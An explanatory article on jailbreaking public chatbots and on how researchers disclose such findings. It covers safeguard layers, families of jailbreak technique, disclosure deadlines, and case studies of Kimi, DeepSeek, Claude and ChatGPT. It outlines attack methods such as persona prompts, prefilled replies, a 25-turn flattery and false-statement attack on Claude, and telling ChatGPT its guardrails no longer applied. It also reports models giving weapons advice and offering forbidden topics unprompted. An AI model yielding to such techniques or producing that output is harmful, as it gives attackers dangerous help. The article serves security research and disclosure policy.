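# Jailbreaking of deployed chatbots: how security researchers find harmful output and report it

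## Jailbreaks, chatbot safeguards and vulnerability disclosure

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces output the developer meant to block. The best-known targets are public chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse requests for things like a working computer virus or instructions for making a nerve agent, and add further checks around the model. Security firms, academics and hobbyists attack these defences to find weaknesses before others do, a practice called red teaming. A tester who succeeds then has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before going public and how much detail to publish. People who work in software security have argued over the same decisions for decades, and most of the vocabulary for reporting jailbreaks comes from their field.

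The word "jailbreak" came from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Some people in the industry prefer "bypass". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. The post is about the return of Claude Fable 5, a model the company had suspended when a jailbreak report led to a US government order.

### One request, from the user to the reply

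Suppose someone asks a shop's customer-service chatbot to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Before the conversation starts, the shop has given the model behind the chatbot a system prompt, a block of hidden instructions on what role to play, which subjects to keep to and what to decline. The model processes the system prompt and the user's words as one stretch of text. It has been trained to give the system prompt more weight, but this is a learned tendency, and a user can sometimes supply text that outweighs the instructions or changes how the model interprets them. Getting a chatbot to recite its system prompt is less serious. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

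The next stage is refusal training, in which the developer uses many examples of harmful requests to train the model to decline them before release. The model generalises imperfectly from these examples to new requests. A jailbreak that exploits this weakness puts the ransomware request in a form that the model does not connect with the ones it learned to refuse.

Many developers now supplement the model's own refusals with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or replies and block those they classify as harmful. On Fable 5, when a request trips a classifier, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Classifiers make the attacker's task harder because the same prompt must look harmless to the classifier and still make sense to the model. If a classifier also reads the reply, the reply must look harmless too.

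Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and the developer chooses which error to prefer. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but frustrates more programmers. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

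The last layer works after the conversation has ended. Staff and automated tools search stored traffic for patterns of misuse, so an attacker can evade this layer only by leaving nothing that stands out. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can study and counter jailbreaks, though it admits the rule hurts it with customers. Monitoring cannot undo an answer the attacker has already read, but it can lead to a closed account or a better classifier.

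Access limits add another layer of protection. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. The company calls the whole arrangement "defence in depth", meaning that each layer is imperfect and the developer relies on an attacker not getting through all of them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* criticises AI restrictions as "words guarding words", rules written in language and applied by a probabilistic system. That description fits system prompts, refusal training and classifiers well but fits access limits poorly, because clever phrasing will not make a member of the public an approved customer.

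### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Journalists often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to defeat the safeguards to get forbidden output. In prompt injection, a third party hijacks the system by planting text where it will read it, and the user is the victim. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to summarise a web page on which someone has hidden an instruction to forward the user's private messages.

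Jailbreaks and prompt injection both arise because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions it should follow and text it should only process, and one attack can involve both. The label matters to anyone reporting a flaw, because prompt injection often ends in something security teams already recognise as a breach, such as stolen data, while a jailbreak may produce only text on the attacker's own screen. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) counted the two separately in AI companies' disclosure policies and found the companies far more willing to accept reports of prompt injection.

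### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak may bypass a chatbot's safeguards for one type of harmful request or for all of them. In June 2026, Anthropic defined three grades of jailbreak breadth, based on what the classifiers let through.

A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers that falls within the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous zone next to it. The user obtains something the developer blocked out of caution, such as help with a routine code check, but none of the core harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours with the same technique, so the attacker doesn't have to start over for each request.

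The scheme relies on the developer to draw the line between cautious over-blocking and real harm, which determines whether a jailbreak counts as minor. This is a weakness because a serious jailbreak makes the developer look bad. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

How broadly a jailbreak works is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because they limit what an attacker can do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that a limited jailbreak in a high-risk field is still dangerous. (Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS and has reported jailbreaks himself; Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.) The two positions are closer than they seem, because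 Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow technique when a single output is grave enough, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

Universal jailbreaks exist for leading models. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited one that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks.

### Families of technique

There are thousands of jailbreaks, but most belong to a few families. In persona jailbreaks, the user asks the model to answer as an invented character who has no rules. The best-known example, "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), began circulating online among ChatGPT users at the end of 2022 and is now of historical interest. Fictional or professional framing presents the harmful request as part of a story, a piece of scholarship or a security test. Gradual escalation is a multi-turn attack that starts with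 harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several messages. Disguised text changes the characters or language of a request so that a filter fails to recognise it. Automated search uses a program, often another language model, to generate many variants and keep those that succeed.

Older types of jailbreak are still in use. TechRadar reported that Google's threat intelligence analysts had observed state-sponsored groups using persona-driven jailbreaks, and that a Chinese group known as UNC2814 had used fabricated scenarios to get help researching flaws in router firmware.

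Attackers also combine techniques from different families. A jailbreaker who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" said he had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 by combining disguised characters, requests spread over a long conversation, and fictional and academic framing, according to @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese report published within a week of the model's launch. These are his own claims, and Anthropic had not published a detailed response when the article appeared. There is better evidence that combinations work in research by one of the two people who wrote the August essay, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models, all from mixtures of simple, publicly available techniques.

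### What testers try to obtain

Security firms most often try to elicit malicious code, which they have the skill to judge. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes ransomware, spyware, programs that wipe data, tools for evading antivirus software, the servers from which attackers control infected machines, and sabotage of power or water systems. The company places "high-risk dual use" work, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), below these. Professional testers do this work every day, and they differ from criminals only in being authorised to do it. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block this work too, until it has better ways of limiting access to known good actors.

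Weapons advice ranges from explosives and firearms to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It overlaps with help in planning violence, such as choosing a target or preparing an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Testers of chatbots that produce pictures also look for sexual images, especially of real people or children, and for graphic violence. The remaining category is fraud, which includes scam messages, impersonation and fake documents.

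Chatbot developers have no common list of forbidden output. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud that involves no malware, cheating in games or automated copying of websites. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and the company does not regard others as harmful. A tester who gets a chatbot to write a scam letter may therefore have broken a safeguard, or that chatbot may have had no safeguard against scam letters. Alarming output can also be wrong, such as code that does not run or a recipe that fails. If a tester cannot check the output safely, the test shows that the chatbot complied but leaves open whether the answer would have helped anyone.

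### Coordinated disclosure in software

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the program's maker (the vendor), publish it or keep it secret. After a long struggle over these choices, researchers and software companies reached a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. Both sides then keep the flaw secret for a period, called an embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. The vendor then releases the fix, and one or both sides publish an advisory explaining the flaw and what users should do about it.

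A coordinator can step in when a vendor does not answer or when several vendors share the flaw. The oldest coordinator is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or time is short. If they accept, they try to contact the vendor and start planning a public Vulnerability Note. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the note credits the finder unless the finder declines, and CERT/CC will post a vendor's statement even if the vendor disputes its assessment.

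CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Under its policy, the 45 days start at the initial report, but its guide for vendors starts them at the first attempt to contact the vendor, which matters if the vendor is hard to find. CERT/CC publishes sooner if there are signs that attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the flaw requires changes to a technical standard. According to the policy, 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation, so a shorter one would not realistically help. CERT/CC also rejects indefinite silence, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel that they must publish on their own to make the vendor act.

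Elsewhere the usual disclosure deadline is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped establish. From 2021 the team gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they met the deadline, allowed another 30 days for users to install it. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). It would withhold all technical details, so that the public would learn of the flaw early without learning how to exploit it.

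That policy ended on 13 November 2026, when Project Zero announced the change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The team now publishes after 90 days, whether or not the flaw is fixed, with no extra month. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team argues that language models have made secrecy less useful because they help attackers find the same flaw during the embargo and turn a published fix into a working attack faster. Vendors objected that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws and that a harsh deadline could push them to handle Project Zero's reports before more serious ones, so the team is shortening the deadline in stages.

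AI companies now find flaws in other people's software too, and their disclosure deadlines also differ. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported after that, the company aims to share details after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. It still generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a type of buffer that Project Zero has just dropped as pointless. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default. Both policies cover flaws that the companies report to others, and neither sets a deadline for jailbreaks that outsiders report to Anthropic or OpenAI.

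Such reports come under different arrangements. A vulnerability disclosure policy states which flaws a company accepts reports about, how to report them and what the reporter may do. A bug bounty adds payment for reports, and Piao and colleagues cite research showing that bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security spending. Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against people who test in good faith and within set rules. Testing often breaks a product's terms of use, so without this promise, researchers who report a flaw could be giving the company evidence to use against them.

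Jailbreaks fit awkwardly into all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* welcomes reports of jailbreaks but directs them to a different address from reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security channels, so it is unclear whether safe harbour covers someone who has deliberately drawn harmful output from a chatbot.

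### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Companies have some reason to treat jailbreaks separately from ordinary software vulnerabilities. An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote, and it will usually fail in the same way when given the same input under the same conditions. A language model follows statistical patterns learned from data and normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt and then answer the same prompt a minute later. A vendor's engineer who tries a reported jailbreak once and sees a refusal has learned very little, so a useful report needs to state how often the technique worked and over how many attempts.

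Developers train their models on similar text and by similar methods, and a jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot sometimes works on another's. Software products can also share a flaw, usually because they contain the same component, and a coordinator can trace who uses that component. Nobody has a similar list of the chatbots that a jailbreak affects, so the finder has to try it on each one. If one developer publishes the jailbreak after fixing its own chatbot, attackers may use it against the others.

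A programmer can often correct a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A jailbreak can't be fixed that way, because a language model's behaviour is spread across billions of numerical values. The developer can retrain the model or add a classifier, but both alter behaviour well beyond the reported case. After the report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next variation on it.

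How much this excuses is disputed. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within about two and a half weeks of the government's order. The contrast with ordinary software is also less clear than it seems. Project Zero often debated with vendors whether a bug counted as fixed, and under its new policy publication no longer depends on the answer.

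A chatbot developer that runs the model on its own servers can protect every user at once by adding a new classifier, without waiting for millions of people to install an update. But anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall those copies or add a classifier to them. A jailbreak that works on a copy will keep working for as long as someone keeps the file.

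## Moonshot's Kimi: weapons and assassination advice

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, makes a family of models called Kimi. The public can use Kimi through a free website and app, and programmers can pay to connect their own software to it through an API. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. In July 2026 Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke two of the models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got advice from them on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations.

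### From the first email to the BBC

Moonshot put K3 online on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, according to Anzen Research, which audited the model. Mindgard first emailed Moonshot about the jailbreak on the day the weights came out and wrote again about a week later, according to *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian retelling of the BBC's report. Mindgard published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. It also took its findings to the BBC, which ran the story on 29 September.

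Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked the company for comment. bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) dates the BBC's request to September. Moonshot's reported statements do not contradict this account. But no outlet reported which address Mindgard wrote to, whether anyone responsible for security read the emails, or whether Mindgard asked a coordinator for help.

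Forty-seven days is two days longer than CERT/CC allows and about half of Project Zero's 90 days. Mindgard had heard nothing from Moonshot, so it had no sign that a fix was being prepared.

### What Kimi produced

Mindgard used a series of complex instructions to get past Kimi's safeguards. Peter Garraghan, the firm's founder, told the BBC World Service programme *Tech Life* that a jailbroken Kimi would discuss any subject. He said it would also "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious" and was "inventive and creative" about it.

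That sounds closer to a universal jailbreak than a narrow one, but the evidence for its breadth is Garraghan's description. No outlet reported how many requests Mindgard tried, on how many subjects, or how often the technique worked. The model's unprompted suggestions could help an attacker who does not know what to ask next, but they could also mislead the attacker, because a model that invents freely will get some things wrong.

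Ghosh reported in the Indian newspaper Mint that the researchers did not establish whether Kimi's information on biological weapons or assassinations was usable. The public evidence does not show whether Kimi repeated textbook biology, produced confident nonsense or gave real help. Biologists could have graded the answers without laboratory work, but no outlet mentions such a review. Mindgard says the safeguards should have prevented the conversation, whatever the quality of the answers.

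Mindgard says it withheld key technical details needed to reproduce the jailbreak, according to Geekweek's Polish report *Złamano zabezpieczenia Moonshot AI. Modele Kimi zaczęły planować cyberataki i groźne działania*. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test and have to trust Mindgard, whose business is testing AI security. *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* (וולמן, 2026), published by the Israeli news site ynet, reports that Moonshot did not reject the findings, which gives Mindgard's account some support.

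### Code on Moonshot's computers

Mindgard also said it was confident that a jailbroken copy of K2.6 would let hackers run code on the model's computing resources and connect to the internet, which would make Kimi a possible base for cyberattacks. וולמן reports that these resources were Moonshot's, while Ghosh describes them only as connected to the model.

Many chatbots can write and run a program, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. The program runs on a computer the developer provides, normally inside a sandbox, which limits what the program can reach. If a jailbreak let a stranger run any program there with an open internet connection, the stranger could attack other people's systems from Moonshot's machines, and the victims would trace the attack to Moonshot.

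This resembles an ordinary security flaw much more than the weapons advice does. Moonshot's engineers could block outgoing connections or restrict what programs may do, without retraining the model. They could then check the fix by testing whether a connection still goes through. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of the model supplies their own computer, so this flaw would not give them access to Moonshot's machines. Coordinated disclosure suits a problem like this, and even a security team that ignores jailbreak reports would have reason to answer this one.

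The evidence for this attack is thinner. Mindgard said it was confident that the attack was possible, but no outlet described a demonstration. Running code is a normal feature of these products, so the severity depends on whether the jailbreak gave access that ordinary users don't have. The news reports don't establish whether it did.

### Moonshot's reply and Mindgard's defence

Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. It said it welcomed outside testing as part of building safer AI. It also showed the BBC part of an email it had sent Mindgard asking for more information. In the email, Moonshot wrote that its models had generally shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. In the statements that reached the press, Moonshot did not give the rate or say whether it had changed anything.

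A high refusal rate does not rule out a working jailbreak. If a developer tests only plainly worded harmful requests, a model can refuse nearly all of them and still answer the same requests when they are disguised. Moonshot's figure is relevant to Mindgard's claim only if the internal tests included jailbreaks, and it is unclear from the published extract whether they did.

Moonshot also criticised Mindgard for making the weakness public, according to וולמן. This claim needs some caution because Știrile ProTV, bdnews24.com and Ghosh covered the same BBC report and did not mention any criticism. All of these accounts are second-hand. In Știrile ProTV's version, Garraghan defends the decision to publish, and a writer could have inferred from this that Moonshot had attacked it. ynet also claimed in its headline that the models had taught researchers to make a biological weapon, which is more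 than Mindgard showed.

Garraghan's defence was that Mindgard had told Moonshot beforehand and had withheld the essential details of the method. Both points hold on the known facts. The early notice gave Moonshot a chance to act, and withholding the details made the technique harder for others to use. It is less clear whether two unanswered emails were enough notice, and the answer depends partly on what Moonshot could have fixed.

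### Where a fix can reach

Moonshot can add a classifier to its own website, app and API, or replace the model there, but it cannot change the copies of K2.6 and K3 that other people have downloaded. A fix to Moonshot's filter could therefore improve the refusal rate on its website without changing the model's weights. Anzen Research warns in its audit of K3 that some of its refusal figures measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A tester who reports a jailbreak of an open-weight model needs to say whether they attacked the model itself or the service around it, and none of the news reports makes this clear for Mindgard's weapons findings.

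K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, each have 2.8 trillion parameters, so few individuals can run either model at home. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology report. Many people who use Kimi outside Moonshot's service therefore probably rely on another company's servers. That company can add its own classifier, provided someone tells it about the problem.

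The licence for K3.1 Pro requires a company to sign a separate agreement if it sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot should therefore know who its largest hosts are and could warn them under embargo. The licence does not stop a criminal group or hostile state from keeping a private copy and ignoring the terms.

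Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI, bdnews24.com reported. Private copies also make this harder, because when someone runs Kimi on their own hardware, Moonshot has no conversations to search for signs of misuse. Woodward told the BBC that open models could fall into the wrong hands but could also serve cyber defence, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada yeni skandal*.

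A developer's best chance to deal with a jailbreak is before it releases the model's weights. Moonshot ran K3 on its own servers for 11 days, from 16 to 27 July, before releasing the weights. During that time, it could have retrained the model or held back the weights. Mindgard's first email arrived on 27 July, so even if Moonshot had replied immediately, it would have had little or no time to do either.

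### The British and American test of K3

Four days before Mindgard wrote, two government bodies that test advanced models, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a warning about K3's safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Mindgard's findings on weapons. The testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. They did not mention using a jailbreak, so an attacker may not have needed one for this kind of work.

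They also tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber work in June. Leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never produced the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

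The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route its designers had built in for the attacker.

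These results compare the models' abilities. They can't show whose safeguards are better, because the testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do. The results do help in judging how much harm a jailbreak could cause, since it can only draw out what a model is already able to produce. In July, K3 was a capable hacking assistant but fell well short of the best.

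Moonshot released the weights on schedule. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the licence restrictive.

Moonshot announced that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It did so by removing cybersecurity data from the training material. Unlike a classifier, the resulting gap in the model's knowledge is present in every downloaded copy. A jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned, although someone with the weights and the right data could train the model further.

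The reduction was modest. On Moonshot's own test of exploit writing, the final model solved 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to Metro Libre. A benchmark table printed by IT之家 gives K3.1 Pro 74.7 on ExploitBench, more than twice K3's score in the government test, though different testers may have run the benchmark differently. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, points out that the new model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark despite the missing data. (Alex Colville is an analyst at ASPI, an Australian think tank.)

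### FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

FAR.AI's work on two open-weight models shows that a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be easy to jailbreak. In May 2026 Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese developer, by asking it through DeepSeek's official API for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. When they used three kinds of jailbreak, between 98% and 100% of attempts succeeded in every subject area.

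| Family of technique | Attack success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, reused from a public jailbreak | 100% | about 15 minutes | the user's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | the user's message and the system prompt |
| Prefilled answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | the user's message, the system prompt and the start of the reply |

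The persona jailbreak is the most relevant to a public chatbot because it needs only the message box. The other two techniques require controls that programmers have and users of a chat app normally lack. Someone had already shared the persona jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have found this out before release by trying it on the new model.

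Struppek and colleagues also checked whether the jailbreak made the model less capable, which would have made its harmful answers less useful. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ordinary performance in biology, chemistry and coding. This goes beyond what Mindgard reported, since it suggests that the jailbroken answers were about as good as the model could make them. The finding doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon from those answers.

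The post omits the number of requests and the rule for judging an answer harmful, both of which affect a figure such as 99.6%. The researchers say the attacks could be carried out by people with little skill, but those who timed them were specialists.

FAR.AI repeated the exercise with Moonshot's new model in November. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, on subjects including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

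Moonshot could truthfully report a high refusal rate for a model that behaves like this. Yet three and a half months after Mindgard's first email, Moonshot was offering a model that stopped refusing when faced with a simple, well-known type of attack. The result doesn't show that Mindgard's jailbreak still works, because Mindgard has not published its method and K3.1 Pro is a different model.

A company that hosts Kimi can stop customers from writing the start of the model's reply. No company can stop someone who runs a downloaded copy from doing so, because that person controls all the text the model processes. Closed models are not always harder to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found that the cost of jailbreaking varied more than a hundredfold across four closed models.

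### Warning the developer of an open-weight model

FAR.AI's stated policy is to tell developers about flaws they can patch, and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. The reasoning is that people who build on an open-weight model, and officials deciding how to respond, need to know about a weakness that will not go away. Private reports have worked for FAR.AI where the developer controlled the model. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved the safety of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

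Struppek and colleagues do not say whether they told DeepSeek before they published. They stress that nobody can patch the released weights, a fact that favours going public under the policy. But they ran every test on DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have protected users by adding a classifier or blocking the known jailbreak, so by FAR.AI's own rule there was something to report. Keeping the persona jailbreak secret would have done little good because it was already on social media. Secrecy was more useful for the other two, which the post describes in general terms without giving their text.

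Moonshot opened the K3.1 Pro API on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, and FAR.AI published on 9 November. By then the policy no longer required FAR.AI to wait for a fix to the weights, because copies already downloaded could not be fixed. A private warning could still have helped Moonshot protect its website and API, and the large hosts protect theirs. A warning in the 12 days before 4 November would have been more useful, because Moonshot could have delayed releasing the weights and retrained the model. A 90-day embargo starting on 23 October would have run until late January, with the weights public for most of it.

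## Claude and ChatGPT: prohibited text, violent images and a partial fix

Before it tested Kimi, Mindgard had jailbroken two of the best-known American chatbots. In February 2026, one of its testers got Anthropic's Claude to produce malicious code and instructions for making explosives. The Verge reported this in May. That same month, Mindgard found that a small change to a popular prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised pictures, which the BBC reported in June.

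### Twenty-five turns with Claude

The tester used Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*. A follow-up post, Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*, once gives the version as 4.6, probably by mistake, since the post gives 4.5 elsewhere. The attack took about 25 turns and combined praise, deference and false statements about what the tester could see on the screen.

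The output became more serious in stages. Early replies included a simple keylogger (a program that records what someone types) and brief descriptions of several crimes. Later output included the skeleton of a ransomware program, which the tester called crude but capable of permanently destroying data. The last reply contained step-by-step instructions for an explosive that terrorists have used in several attacks. Mindgard calls these instructions precise but doesn't mention any review by an explosives expert.

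Mindgard stresses that the tester never asked for any of this, which is true of the words the tester typed but misleading about the exchange. One of Claude's replies included a numbered list of things to explore, and one item mentioned malicious code and weapons. The tester chose that item, chose it again later and encouraged longer answers. Choosing from a list is a kind of request, although Claude supplied the particular subjects and the tester never named an explosive.

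The harmful words were in Claude's replies, so a classifier that read those replies would have found far more to block than one that read only the user's latest message. Mindgard argues that unrequested output does not trigger the same safeguards, but its account does not establish which classifiers, if any, were checking this conversation.

### Profiling a model before attacking it

Mindgard's tester learned how the model tends to respond to different kinds of user, then chose a style of conversation to match, rather than starting from a stock prompt. The tester took clues from Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, which says the model deserves "respectful engagement". In an earlier test, rudeness had made Claude's replies hostile and erratic, so this time the tester tried being polite. Claude's app also displays a summary of the model's reasoning, which showed the tester how Claude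 was interpreting each message.

Attackers of ordinary computer systems also study a target before choosing their tools, but profiling a chatbot makes the result harder to reproduce. The tester adapts each message to the last reply, and replies vary between conversations, so a second tester with the full transcript would soon have to improvise.

Mindgard also attributes the jailbreak to the guidance on respect, but its evidence is weak. The firm refers to the text both as Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training, and as its system instructions, which accompany each conversation. Anthropic could edit the instructions quickly, but would have to retrain the model to undo the effect of the constitution. Mindgard could have tested whether the system instructions made a difference by using Claude through the API without them, but it reports no such comparison. In an earlier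 Mindgard test, the chatbot Grok offered a similar menu of forbidden output after the tester extracted its system prompt, which suggests a model can behave this way without any text about respect.

### Why long conversations can weaken refusals

Each time the user sends a message, a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies. A request that would stand out in an empty chat fits the pattern after twenty friendly exchanges about restricted subjects. Refusal training may also prepare a model less well for long conversations if most of its examples are short.

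A long conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If each turn had an independent 5% chance of producing something forbidden, 25 turns would give a 72% chance of at least one success. Real turns are not independent, because the attacker learns from each reply and builds on it, so the true odds could be higher.

Mindgard's test cannot separate these causes. It also cannot establish the firm's broader claim that jailbroken models "self-escalate", offering worse material unprompted once they have broken one rule. Mindgard bases this claim on two conversations, one with Claude and one with Grok, and the tester kept pushing throughout the Claude conversation. A proper test would need many conversations, including some in which the tester stopped pushing after the first lapse. Mindgard accepts that the effect does not appear in an ordinary, innocent chat.

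### "Gaslighting" a language model

The tester describes the attack as gaslighting, which means lying to people until they doubt their own perception or memory. The tester falsely told Claude that some of its output had not appeared. Claude could not see the tester's screen, so it had no direct way to check the claim. It then produced text expressing doubt about its own abilities and went on to give longer and more harmful answers.

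The tester says the psychological terms do not imply that Claude is conscious, but also writes about making it "feel humble". The evidence for this is the reasoning summary, which is also model-generated and may not accurately describe how Claude reached its answer.

The basic finding that forbidden output followed a mixture of praise and false statements still holds, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. If Claude's supposed self-respect was not the cause, deleting the guidance about respect would leave the weakness in place. Training the model on long conversations in which users make false claims would address what the tester did.

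### ChatGPT's violent pictures

ChatGPT users had been sharing a prompt that produced odd, funny pictures. In early May Mindgard changed a word or two, and the pictures became gruesome, sexualised or both. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a copy of the BBC's report, describes one picture of a dead young woman covered in blood and another of a frightened woman tied up in a dirty room. The people in the pictures were AI-generated adults.

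Mindgard's prompt left the exact subject of the images open but pushed ChatGPT towards extreme content. In July, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* acknowledged that Mindgard had told the model its guardrails no longer applied. Judging by the description in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), Mindgard also encouraged the model to expect graphic material. The prompt was therefore less innocent than Mindgard's founder, Garraghan, suggested when he called it "perfectly innocent-looking" and said ChatGPT had produced the images of "its own volition".

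Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, said the pictures left him in tears. He believes they reflect ChatGPT's training data and that the dead woman is "based on someone", or on a compilation of murdered women. The pictures alone cannot prove this, because an image model can combine what it has learned from portraits, horror films and news photographs without copying a particular victim.

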